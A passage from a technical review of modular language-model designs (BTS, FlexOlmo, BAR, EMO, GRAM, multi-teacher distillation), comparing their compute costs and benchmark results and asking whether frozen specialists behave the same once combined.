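Apart from training, a composed model may need more computation for every token that its users send or receive. BTS has the largest increase relative to its seed, with all 11 billion of its parameters active for each token, compared with 2.7 billion in the seed.

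The extra computation needed to run BTS can cancel what it saves in training, as a rough calculation shows. Upgrading one BTS specialist takes 200 billion tokens, while retraining a single seed-sized model on all three domains would take 600 billion, so the upgrade saves 400 billion. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on one. The upgrade therefore saves as much computation as running the seed on about 1,200 billion tokens. BTS needs roughly three extra seeds' worth of computation for each token it processes, which cancels the saving after about 390 billion tokens. A hospital's internal model might never process that many, but a popular public service would.

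Some designs take less compute to run, but they lose much of the benefit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a version of BTX that uses one feed-forward block per token runs 2.9 billion parameters and averaged 25.7, against 28.1 for BTS and 24.0 for the seed. Averaging the models' weights also scored 25.7, without further training. BAR loses only 0.9 points when it drops from five active experts to four. With three it scores 36.8, and with one it scores 31.1, about the same as the model it started from. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that the model takes more compute to run as domains are added and that better routing is needed.

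FlexOlmo with eight experts has 37 billion parameters. Only 20 billion, those of four experts and the shared layers, are active at a time, but all 37 billion must stay in memory. Shi and colleagues also compared a smaller, three-expert version with OLMo 2 7B, a jointly trained model that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a partly trained model) and used the same amount of further compute. The smaller FlexOlmo scored 52.8 against 49.8, with its largest leads in mathematics (51.0 against 42.6) and code (18.9 against 13.3), but it needs 2.5 times as much computation to run.

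Shi and colleagues attribute this win to specialisation, since different abilities don't have to compete for the same weights. The extra size could explain it equally well. Separating the two explanations would require a jointly trained model that uses as much compute to run as FlexOlmo, and OLMo 2 doesn't. The BAR comparison has a similar bias. The fully retrained model has one feed-forward block per layer and BAR has five, so BAR fell 1.4 points behind a model that uses considerably less compute to run.

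None of these experiments keeps the data, training compute and inference compute all equal, as a fair test would. The comparison between BTX and sparse upcycling comes closest, and the two perform almost equally well in it. The main comparison for BTS includes no jointly trained model.

### When joint training is not an option

Supporters of separate specialists reply that many developers can't do the full retraining these comparisons assume. Morrison and colleagues point out that it requires the original checkpoint from before the final stages of training, along with all the data used in those stages. A developer without that checkpoint can retrain only the later stages. That option scored 47.8, 1.3 points below BAR.

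The reply is sound, but an outsider who had only the finished model could not follow BAR's recipe exactly. BAR's new blocks start from the weights the model had before its final training stages, and its specialists also train on some of the general data used to train the original model.

Shi and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument. Health privacy law, data-protection rules and ownership rights can forbid a hospital or bank to hand over its records, whatever the developer's budget. No joint model exists in that case, so the proper baseline is the best model anyone could build without the records. The public model scored 36.9 in the four-dataset experiment, so FlexOlmo's 47.8 is a large improvement. The missing 3.7 points are relative to a joint model that these data owners could never have had.

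### Specialists that end up in one network

Companies that hold all their own data can train a model's parts together or separately, and in 2026 several of them reported a compromise. They train specialists separately, use them to teach one network, and release that network. This is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "Distillation" means training one model, the student, to imitate another, and "on-policy" means that the student learns from text it has written itself.

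Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version used at the technology company Xiaomi. They first train a general model, then make a copy for each domain and improve it with RL. The specialists are then frozen. A fresh copy of the general model, the student, answers a prompt, and the specialist for that domain reads the answer and gives its own probabilities for every token. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference at each position:

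$$\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_d(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. The student's probabilities are $\pi_\theta$, and those of the specialist for domain $d$ are $\pi_d$. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the student gives them probabilities of 0.5 each and the specialist gives 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is about 0.51. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the difference falls to about 0.04.

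The student has to write its own answers during training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a student trained only on its teachers' answers never learns what to do after making a mistake of its own.

Ma and colleagues compared six ways of producing one model that covers mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the performance of the general model they started with and 1 is that of the separate specialists.

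| Way of getting one model | Share of the specialists' gains |
|---|---|
| Distilling the specialists | 0.937 |
| Joint RL on all domains | 0.882 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.857 |
| Training on the specialists' answers | 0.824 |
| RL on one domain after another | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.328 |

Joint RL came second, achieving 88% of the specialists' gains. This counts against the idea that domains learned together mostly help one another. Training on one domain after another did worse, and accuracy in mathematics dropped while the model learned software engineering. Ma and colleagues were testing their own method, but they also applied it to MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. The distilled model matched or beat its specialists on five of seven tests and scored at most 2.2 points lower on the other two.

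Other developers give similar reasons. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) reports that training on domains in sequence makes the result depend on the order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the joint RL stage entirely by distilling more than ten specialists into one student, to avoid the losses it associates with joint RL and with merging weights. *Motif 3* (2026) reports the same procedure with seven specialists.

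*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* shows why a developer might not want to keep the specialists running. It describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, too many to fit on the accelerators (the chips used for training) at once. The training system kept them in ordinary memory and swapped in one at a time. A BTS-style model, which runs every specialist for every token, would have needed all twelve to answer any question.

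The practice is common but not universal. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) contrasts two other models. Command A's developers averaged the weights of separate specialists, which let teams work in parallel but can leave a model that behaves inconsistently. Nemotron 3 Nano's developers used joint RL, which limits forgetting because no domain is absent from training for long, but requires a more complicated training system. Results also depend heavily on the method. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), a new way of distilling six specialists in text and images kept 97.0% of their average gain, while the best earlier method kept 79.8%.

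Joint training is still useful. DeepSeek-V4 was first trained as a single network on more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages and other text. Separate specialists were trained from it only at a late stage, and the final model is again a single network.

Distillation keeps some of the ease of updating. A developer who keeps the specialists can improve one, leave the rest alone and repeat the last stage, and Ma and colleagues list this independence among the method's advantages. They don't list the ability to withdraw a dataset or trace an answer to a specialist. The distilled network has no separate part that a developer could remove or test alone, so anyone who needs those abilities has to accept the drawbacks of keeping the parts separate.

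## The case for training one network so that it divides into parts

To get the benefits of both joint training and separable parts, some researchers train a single network on all the data but add a rule that sends related text to the same parts of the network. A developer can then take out the parts for one subject and run them alone. BTS and FlexOlmo get their modularity by freezing weights instead.

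In a standard mixture of experts, each token uses only a few experts, but different tokens in the same text use different ones, so even a narrow task needs most of them. Whole experts are also poor units to keep or discard. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that the neurons that matter most for a domain sit in experts that serve other domains too.

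EMO is a mixture of experts designed to avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released it in May 2026. EMO relies on document boundaries rather than assigning each expert a domain in advance. Tokens from the same document usually concern the same subject, and training data normally comes divided into documents. Wang and colleagues argue against assigning domains because labelling a whole training corpus is expensive and many texts have no obvious label. They add that fixed labels impose human categories on the network and leave it unclear which experts should handle a new subject that comes up later.

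### How EMO picks a pool of experts

In each MoE layer, the router gives token $t$ a probability for every expert, written $p_t$. A standard MoE sends the token straight to its $k$ most probable experts. EMO first averages the probabilities over all $T$ tokens of the document and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages. These form the document's pool, $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

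It then sets every probability outside the pool to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_{t,i} = \frac{p_{t,i}}{s_t}$$

Here $p_{t,i}$ is the router's original probability for expert $i$ in the pool, and $s_t$ is the sum of these probabilities over all experts in the pool.

Each token goes to its $k$ most probable experts within the pool, and their rescaled probabilities serve as the gates. A shared expert also processes every token of every document.

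Suppose a layer has four experts besides the shared one, the pool size is two, and each token uses one expert. A document of three tokens might receive these probabilities:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest averages and form the pool. A standard MoE would send token 3 to expert 4. EMO excludes expert 4 because it is outside the pool, then rescales the token's probabilities for experts 1 and 2 from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, so token 3 goes to expert 1. Training then adjusts expert 1 to handle it. If token 3 is a common word such as "the", expert 1 learns to process "the" in documents of this kind, and a developer who later keeps only experts 1 and 2 still has a model that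 can write whole sentences.

The average covers the whole document, so the rule applies only in training, when the full text is available. After training, a developer either makes all the experts available or chooses a subset in advance.

### The pool size and the balancing penalty

A smaller pool forces the experts to specialise but gives the network less freedom. Wang and colleagues first fixed the size at 32 of the 128 experts, which worked well only for subsets of about that size. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, this version scored 36.6 with 32 experts but 33.6 with all of them. They therefore drew a random size for each document, from the number of experts that a token uses up to all the experts the router can choose from. The full model then scored 38.1 and the 32-expert subset 37.0, so random sizes did not lower the score even at the size used to train the first version.

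The pool also conflicts with load balancing, the penalty that keeps a router from sending too few tokens to some experts. EMO uses nearly the same penalty as BTX. Apart from a constant factor, it is the number of experts times the sum, over all experts, of each one's share of the tokens multiplied by the average probability the router assigns it. The penalty's effect depends on how much text these shares and averages cover. Suppose there are four experts and two equally long documents, one using experts 1 and 2 equally and the other using experts 3 and 4 equally. The penalty computed for each document separately is 4 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2, twice its value under perfect balance, so training would push the router to spread each document's tokens over all four experts. If the penalty is computed over both documents together, every share and average is ¼ and the penalty is 1, the value for perfect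 balance.

Many training systems compute the penalty separately on each processor, which may hold only a few documents at a time. EMO pools the expert counts across processors, as Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed for ordinary MoEs in *Demons in the Detail*. When they balanced over 4 sequences, their model used its experts about equally for code, mathematics and literature. With 512 sequences, it used some experts clearly more than others for each subject, and its MMLU score rose from 41.6 to 43.5. Balancing over a small random sample of tokens from the whole batch gave almost the same improvement, so the benefit comes from the variety of the text, and the number of tokens matters little.

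Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, confirmed the effect at Amazon, in 98 small models and then in larger ones with 9.6 billion parameters. The small models learned from Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, which made the right division obvious and allowed a direct test of fixed labels. Forcing every token to go to its own language's experts gave the worst predictions, partly because digits, punctuation and names occur in every language. Forcing only about half the tokens, those most typical of their language, and letting the router place the rest gave the best predictions, ahead of every router that learned without labels. The result supports Wang and colleagues' objection to rigid domains, but it also suggests that good labels, applied to only some tokens, can improve on what a router learns without them.

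### Running a fraction of the model

EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including the shared one, and 8 are active at a time. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on a final 50 billion with a falling learning rate. For comparison, they trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data.

To extract a part, they ran sample questions from one domain through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average probability, and deleted all but the top few. One sample was enough if it included a few worked questions. For MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, they chose a separate subset of experts for each subject, such as physics or history, and averaged the results.

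| Test | Standard MoE, all experts | EMO, all experts | EMO, 32 experts | EMO, 16 experts | EMO, 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 41.4 | 39.9 | 36.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 16.6 | 14.7 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.2 | 6.9 |

EMO loses about 1 point when it keeps 25% of its experts and about 3 when it keeps 12.5%. The standard MoE loses about 10 and 15 points under the same cuts. Guessing scores 25 on MMLU's four-option questions, so losing 15 points removes most of the standard model's gain over chance, while losing 3 removes about a sixth of EMO's. The difference also shows in the models' written answers. When asked how much longer one boy slept than another, EMO with 8 experts per layer worked out the correct answer of 3 hours, while the standard model with 8 wrote "Olivia" and then repeated the number 2005.

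The full EMO model is ahead of the standard MoE on MMLU but behind on the other four groups of tests, including GSM8K's school maths problems (12.0 against 13.9) and a set of five tests in which the model writes its own answers (57.9 against 59.7). Any one of these gaps could be chance, but EMO also trailed on the same four groups in a shorter pair of training runs, on 130 billion tokens, so the pools probably do lower scores slightly. Wang and colleagues' description of the full model as matching the standard MoE is therefore slightly generous.

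In the shorter runs, EMO's 32-expert subsets also equalled or beat a standard MoE trained with only 32 experts. The subsets did worse on MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of unrelated subjects. Wang and colleagues leave this category out of their averages because it doesn't test a specific domain, and they take the poor result as a sign that EMO's abilities sit in particular groups of experts. The result also means the method only suits deployments whose subject the developer knows in advance.

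Developers who already have a standard MoE can get part of the benefit by adding the pools late in training. Wang and colleagues trained their standard model on a trillion tokens, then applied the pools only for the final 50 billion, about 5% of the training. The resulting model scored 42.3 on MMLU with all its experts and 38.8 with 32. That loss of 3.5 points is larger than EMO's 1.4 but much smaller than the standard model's.

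### Topics and word classes

To see what the experts had specialised in, Wang and colleagues recorded the router's probabilities for the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters with similar patterns. Claude Code, an AI system, then wrote a short description of each cluster. EMO's clusters matched subjects such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections, while the standard MoE's matched word classes such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, nearly all the tokens of a health article fall into the health cluster. In the standard model, the largest share of the same tokens falls into a cluster for possessives and definite articles, along with tokens from any other text that uses "the" or "your".

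Part of this follows from the training rule, which makes the tokens of one document share experts. The real finding is that different health articles also share experts, which the rule doesn't require. In a second test that supports this finding, Wang and colleagues compared expert use across 24 human-defined subject categories of web pages, on a scale where 1 means identical use. Most pairs of categories scored above 0.6 in the standard MoE and below 0.4 in EMO, and related subjects had more similar expert use than unrelated ones. The separation is clearest in the later layers, while the early layers of both models show little division by subject.

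### An earlier attempt

EMO's closest predecessor is ModuleFormer, a design that Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, also trained without domain labels. Its experts include attention heads as well as feed-forward blocks, and its training minimises this quantity:

$$L_{\text{MI}} = -H(m) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} H(m \mid x)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is high when the router spreads its choices evenly over the modules $m$ and low when it concentrates them on a few. The first term rewards even use of the modules across a batch $\mathcal{X}$ of tokens, and the second rewards a concentrated choice for each token $x$.

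Shen and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters in this way. They then trained it further on Python code, with an added term that favoured using fewer modules, and deleted the modules it used least. They could remove 40% to 50% of the parameters without lowering the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test. They also added new modules for Vietnamese and kept the old ones frozen. Vietnamese accuracy rose from 58.4 to 68.0, but English fell from 80.9 to 74.5. They had warned that this could happen if the router started sending English text to the new modules. A penalty on using the new modules reduced the English loss from 6.4 points to 2.2, but also cut the Vietnamese gain from 9.6 points to 4.6.

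When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, it did no better than a standard MoE and deteriorated badly with fewer than 40% of its experts. Shen and colleagues had trained a version with a standard balancing penalty, which had similar test scores and separated domains less clearly, so Wang and colleagues are not quite right to object that they compared ModuleFormer only with dense models. But Shen and colleagues didn't try deleting experts from that version, so they never showed that ModuleFormer's own penalty made the deletions harmless. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because the penalty's formula treats each token separately, and a router could satisfy it by sending prepositions to one module and digits to another. EMO's rule covers whole documents, which nearly always contain both.

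### Retraining a part and watching the experts

Wang and colleagues also hope that developers could maintain a model like EMO in pieces. In a preliminary test, they extracted a 32-expert subset, trained it further by itself, and put it back in place of the original 32 experts. The full model improved but did not match the retrained subset working alone, possibly because the router could again send tokens to the 96 experts that had missed the extra training. Wang and colleagues give no scores and don't report whether other domains suffered, so the test shows only that some of the gain carries over. They list updating a module without disrupting the full model as an open question.

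They make two further proposals that they haven't tested. The first is that developers of a product for children could switch off the experts associated with gambling or adult content. The second is that developers could monitor which experts are active and have someone check an answer more closely when, for example, the model answers a mathematics question while relying heavily on experts associated with creative writing or low-quality web pages. Because the early layers divide so little by subject, such a monitor would probably have to concentrate on the later ones.

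### No record of which data shaped which part

EMO's experts specialize by subject, but nobody assigned data to them. The router chose each document's pool of experts, and the router kept changing throughout training. Pools ranged from 8 experts to all 127 that the router could choose from, so an average document had access to about half the experts in a layer. The shared expert and the attention layers trained on all the data. If a newspaper asked for the removal of its archive, a developer could find the experts that are most active on news today, but other publishers' articles trained those experts too, and the archive may have shaped many other experts. In FlexOlmo, by contrast, the developer knows which block trained on which owner's data.

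Joint training can keep such a record if people supply the labels. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general technique, which blocks selected training updates so that chosen data changes only a chosen region of the network. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) uses it in GRAM, a method developed at the research company AE Studio with the AI developer Anthropic. GRAM adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology. When the network trains on virology text, it predicts with both its general weights and the virology neurons, but the updates go mainly to the virology neurons. A developer can later delete those neurons or keep them for trusted users. With four such subjects, one training run gives 16 possible configurations.

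Not all of the training text has to be labelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that once a region of the network has been set aside for a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also tends to change that region more than the rest. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half their data and found that GRAM still confined the sensitive subjects better than training without the labelled texts did.

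GRAM divides far less of the network than EMO does. In an experiment with an 800-million-parameter model, each of the four sensitive subjects supplied about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text, and everything learned from the general text stayed in one undivided block. The groups of neurons depend on that block and, unlike an EMO subset, can't run alone. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the experiments measured only how well the models predict text, and that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

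## Whether a frozen specialist still behaves the same once connected

Supporters of frozen specialists want to apply what they know about a part to the whole. A developer who tests a mathematics specialist, freezes it and connects it to other models expects it to behave as it did in the test. Freezing alone doesn't guarantee this. A frozen layer always produces the same result from the same hidden state, but the other models can change the hidden state it receives.

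Even a small change to a frozen specialist's state can change what its later layers compute. In the earlier example of a hub-into-experts layer, the mathematics specialist had reached the state (0, 4), and mixing in the hub's state moved it to (0.5, 3). Suppose a neuron in the specialist's next layer outputs the second number minus 3.5, or zero if the result is negative. The neuron outputs 0.5 when the specialist runs alone but 0 in the composed model. Every later layer that depends on this neuron then also receives a different input, although the specialist's weights are the same.

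*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) draws the same distinction for small networks made of connected sub-networks. A network has structural modularity when it has few connections between its parts, and functional modularity when the parts do different jobs. Networks with moderately high structural modularity could have almost no functional modularity, and only very sparse connections ensured functional modularity. BTS's specialists have separate skills before they are connected, so the result applies only loosely to them. But the stitch layers are dense, since each projection links all 3,072 numbers of one hidden state to all 3,072 of another.

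### What reaches a specialist in BTS

In the standard BTS model, a specialist's first five layers come before any stitch layer, so they compute what they did before. Layers 6 to 10 work on a mixture of the specialist's own state and the seed model's, because the hub has not yet received anything from the other specialists. The hub has received their states by the time it passes out its own again, after layer 15, so a specialist's last five layers depend on which other specialists are in the model.

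Attention spreads these changes through the text, because a layer reads the altered states of earlier tokens as well as the current one. The composed model takes its predictions from the hub and does not use the specialist's own next-token predictions, which the specialist's developers tested.

The layers that collect states for the hub seem to change the specialists' inputs too. One would expect each specialist to continue from its own state $h_i$ after the hub has taken a copy. In both the equations and the pseudocode that Zhang and colleagues give, the specialist instead continues from the projected state:

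$$\tilde{h}_i = W_i h_i$$

Training adjusts the projection $W_i$ to improve the hub's predictions. Closing the specialist's gate would not undo this change, because the gate controls only what the hub receives. The effect is small if $W_i$ stays close to the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how close it stays. The program they ran may also differ from their pseudocode, which contains slips. For instance, if the layer count starts at 1, the pseudocode puts the two kinds of stitch layer in the opposite order to the text.

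### Mathematics in Russian

Zhang and colleagues' experiment on Russian mathematics, compared earlier with retraining, is also the best available test of the gains and losses from connecting specialists. They joined only the Russian and mathematics specialists, leaving out the seed model because it had already been trained on mathematics and many languages. With only two models there was no hub, so the stitch layers alternated between passing the Russian specialist's states to the mathematics specialist and passing states the other way.

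They also trained a second set of versions on an equal mixture of the two specialists' original data, without the Russian mathematics used for the first set. The English scores below are from GSM8K, and the Russian scores are from 250 GSM8K problems translated into Russian.

The mathematics specialist alone scored 20.5 in English and 10.8 in Russian, and the Russian specialist alone scored 9.5 in English and 9.6 in Russian. Both did worse in Russian than the seed model, which scored 12.8.

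| Joined model | English, after specialists' data | English, after Russian mathematics | Russian, after specialists' data | Russian, after Russian mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTS (frozen) | 19.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| BAM with frozen specialists | 18.1 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| BTX, soft routing (retrained) | 18.0 | 17.6 | 12.4 | 17.6 |
| BAM (retrained) | 20.5 | 19.3 | 10.8 | 18.4 |

When the stitch layers were trained on the specialists' own data, BTS kept most of the mathematics specialist's ability in English but gained no joint skill. Training them on Russian mathematics data raised the Russian score to 16.0, well above either specialist, but lowered the English score to 13.3, compared with the specialist's 20.5. That English loss is about 95 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, too many to put down to chance. The Russian gain over the better specialist is less certain, at only 13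 questions out of 250. Translation between English and Russian hardly changed.

We can't tell from the English score alone where the loss occurred. The stitch layers had trained only on Russian text, so they may have given the mathematics specialist too little weight on English questions. Or the specialist itself may have done worse at mathematics because it received states from the Russian model. A researcher could separate these explanations by attaching the specialist's original output layer to its last hidden state inside the composed model, then comparing its predictions with those it makes alone. Zhang and colleagues report no such test. Either way, a developer who relied on the specialist's score of 20.5 would have misjudged the composed model.

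More surprisingly, performance in English fell less when the specialists were retrained than when they were frozen. After training on Russian mathematics, BAM and BTX with soft routing were 1.2 and 2.9 points below the mathematics specialist, while the two designs with frozen specialists were 5.3 and 7.2 points below. Retraining did not always keep the loss this small. A version of BTX that uses one block per token fell 4.9 points short, so a developer who knows only whether the weights changed can infer little about changes in behaviour.

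At the other extreme, BTM's specialists exchange no hidden states. BTM matched the better specialist exactly in English mathematics and in translation both ways, but it scored 9.6 in Russian mathematics, the same as the Russian specialist alone. Its specialists stay independent, and the combination can do nothing that they can't do separately. BTS gained a joint ability by letting each specialist's hidden states affect the other's later layers, but this also makes the specialists' separate test results an unreliable guide to how they behave once connected.

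### Reading from a specialist and writing into it

The hub can read a specialist's hidden state without affecting the specialist, or it can also write its own state into the specialist. Zhang and colleagues compared standard BTS, in which the hub does both, with versions in which it only reads.

| Version | Does the hub write into the specialists? | Average of eight general tests | Russian mathematics |
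|---|---|---|---|
| BTS, four stitch layers | Yes | 28.1 | 16.0 |
| Four stitch layers, reading only | No | 28.4 | 11.6 |
| One stitch layer after the last layer | No | 27.0 | – |
| BTM | No | 26.9 | 9.6 |

The version that only reads from the specialists beats standard BTS on seven of the eight general tests, though by 1 point at most, so writing into the specialists brought no benefit on ordinary tasks. Reading their states at several depths did help, since a single stitch layer at the very end scored about the same as BTM. Going from four stitch layers to ten left the average at 28.1, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that ten layers needed more training.

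Writing does seem to matter for Russian mathematics, where the standard version answered 40 of the 250 questions correctly and the reading-only version answered 29. (With only two models, one of them has to act as the hub even in the reading-only version.) So a developer has a reason to give up some of the specialists' independence, by letting them alter one another's states, only if they need to work on a problem together. A developer who just wants a good general model can let the hub read and never write, without any measurable loss.

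Even a read-only connection may change what a specialist computes. If the program follows the published equations, the specialist still continues from its projected state. Its computation would then not depend on which other specialists were present, as long as its projections stayed the same, but it could differ from what the specialist computed alone.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives the most direct sign that a frozen model can perform worse at its own specialty once connected. They made the mathematics specialist the hub and the seed model one of the specialists around it, so the answers came from the mathematics specialist's side of the network. Although 15% of the stitching data was mathematics, the specialist's GSM8K score fell from 20.5 alone to 15.6 when connected, and its score on competition problems fell from 10.1 to 5.7. The last stitch layer adds the other models'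 states after the specialist's final layer, so the specialist's own layers may not account for the whole fall. With the seed model as hub, the composed model scored 20.2 on GSM8K and 10.6 on the competition problems.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, built a method on the same distinction, for adding LoRA adapters to one model. (They are a different group from the inventors of BTM.) An adapter detects certain directions in a layer's input and changes certain directions in its output. In the simplest case, an old skill detects direction $a_1$ in the input $x$ and adds a multiple of $b_1$ to the output. Their method, READ, adds a new skill with directions $a_2$ and $b_2$ like this:

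$$\Delta = b_1 (a_1 \cdot x) + b_2 \left( c\, (a_1 \cdot x) + d\, (a_2 \cdot x) \right)$$

Only $c$ and $d$ change during training. The new skill can use, through $c$, what the old one detects, but nothing the new skill detects affects the multiple of $b_1$. Li, Yang and colleagues argue that this preserves the old skill's function by construction.

That is true of the first term for a given $x$. But the layer adds the two terms and passes on the sum, so the next layer, including the part of the old skill that sits there, receives a different input. Li, Yang and colleagues allow for this by counting an addition as successful if old tasks lose no more than 2 points on average and no single task loses more than 5. They also use data from the old tasks each time they train a new connection. In 24 of 32 sequences of additions, READ's final model beat the best of fourteen other ways of combining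 the same adapters into one set of weights. These results support restricting the direction of exchange, but they do not show that the restriction guarantees independence.

### Blocks that depend on their partners

FlexOlmo and BAR have no hub, but they combine their specialists' feed-forward blocks in every layer. Each block receives a hidden state that other specialists' blocks helped produce in earlier layers, so the same problem arises. Both methods prepare the specialists for it during training.

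In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains a new block beside a frozen copy of the public model's block, so the new block learns to work with the public one. Because all owners use the same public block, their blocks should also work with each other. Shi and colleagues call this training the experts to coordinate. They found that when each owner instead continues training a whole model separately, the models drift too far from one another and from the original public model.

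To measure the benefit of this coordination, Shi and colleagues built a version without it. That version averaged 38.8, against 46.7 for FlexOlmo before any tuning of the router. In mathematics it scored 19.3, against 51.5 for FlexOlmo and 50.4 for a separately trained mathematics specialist tested by itself, so most of the specialist's ability became unusable when the parts were joined. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because they removed several features in turn and don't make clear whether the version without coordination also lacked two aids to routing. A version that lacked only those two aids scored 44.4 overall and 44.9 in mathematics, so the missing coordination would still account for most of the loss.

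This is good evidence that developers can make specialists compatible without pooling their data, but the compatibility comes from how the specialists train, not from freezing them afterwards. The preparation is also incomplete, because each block trains only with the public block and is not combined with other owners' blocks until after training. Partly to make up for this, Shi and colleagues add a negative number to each new block's routing score, which makes the router more selective about which text it sends to that block.

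Morrison and colleagues also train each BAR specialist as a pair, with a frozen block from the initial model. They then join four such specialists and the initial model's block, making five experts in all. Varying how many of them process each token changes the scores greatly, although the weights stay the same:

| Active experts | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 31.6 | 86.5 |
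| 2 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 44.5 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 42.2 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

The mathematics specialist and its frozen partner scored 55.8 on mathematics as a pair, so two experts are enough if they are the right two. The joined model still contained the trained mathematics block but got almost no benefit from it when two of the five experts were active, scoring 23.4 compared with the initial model's 23.6.

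Morrison and colleagues don't explain the jump between three and four experts. The router may often rank the mathematics or code block fourth, which would do little harm when all five run but would leave that block out when only three do. The gates or the averaged attention layers might also depend on contributions from several blocks at once. Safety and tool use hold up much better with few experts, so some skills depend less than others on running several.

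When Morrison and colleagues added experts one at a time, scores in the existing domains stayed fairly stable, and they concluded that the experts "do not interfere with each other". The results with fewer active experts limit that conclusion to a model that runs all or nearly all of them. Running fewer saves computation, but the resulting model's abilities could not have been predicted from the specialists' separate scores or from the full model's score.

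### Passing a converted state to a frozen model

NinaXander shows more clearly what happens when a frozen layer receives an unfamiliar state. In this work, Kotama and colleagues used a trained converter to link two frozen models with different architectures. One was RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent network that reads text with a running memory, and the other was Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer.

Tests on two sets of science questions covered four junctions between Pythia and RWKV in each direction. In all 16 cases the joined model was significantly less accurate than Pythia alone, which scored 65.3 on ARC-Easy and 81.0 on SciQ. The best combination on ARC-Easy, five layers of Pythia followed by 27 of RWKV, scored 62.2 on that test and 69.2 on SciQ.

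A control experiment bears more directly on frozen specialists. Kotama and colleagues passed Pythia's own hidden state through the converter and back into Pythia, so every layer on both sides of the junction belonged to the same frozen model. With the junction after the fifth layer, the scores fell to 62.2 and 74.8, although the only change was a slight distortion of the state. Averaged over all layers, the converter recovered about 71% of the variation in Pythia's states.

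The damage also depended heavily on the text. The converter was trained only on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. On held-out Alpaca text, the combination of five Pythia layers and 27 RWKV layers had a perplexity of 3.85, close to RWKV's 3.42. On Wikipedia articles its perplexity was 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV alone and 16.2 for Pythia. BTS's stitch layers should be less fragile, because they train on next-token prediction and connect copies of one seed model. Still, the fall in English mathematics performance after stitching on Russian text suggests that they too can work well on text like their training data and badly on other text.

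Closely matching hidden states don't guarantee the same behavior either. Kotama and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and Xin (2026), who translated hidden states between small Pythia models and recovered 88% of the variation. When they replaced the receiving model's states with the translated ones, the model still did worse on questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the missing 12% evidently included something its later layers needed.

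### Other measurements of interference

Researchers measure interference more often when adapters are merged into a single set of weights, though the adapters then no longer exist separately. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes a simple sequential merge of four adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 62.8% to 44.5% on the programming test HumanEval, but only from 15.4% to 14.2% on a set of harder mathematics problems. A single average score would have hidden these differences. Including a defective adapter roughly doubled the loss on GSM8K, so damage from one bad adapter can be mistaken for a conflict between good ones. More careful merging methods avoided most of the loss on GSM8K.

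*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that after adapters were merged, written-out reasoning that had been latent in the model reappeared in its answers. An accuracy test could miss this change, which the paper traces to conflicts in the final layers. The result counts against the assumption that adapters' effects simply add up.

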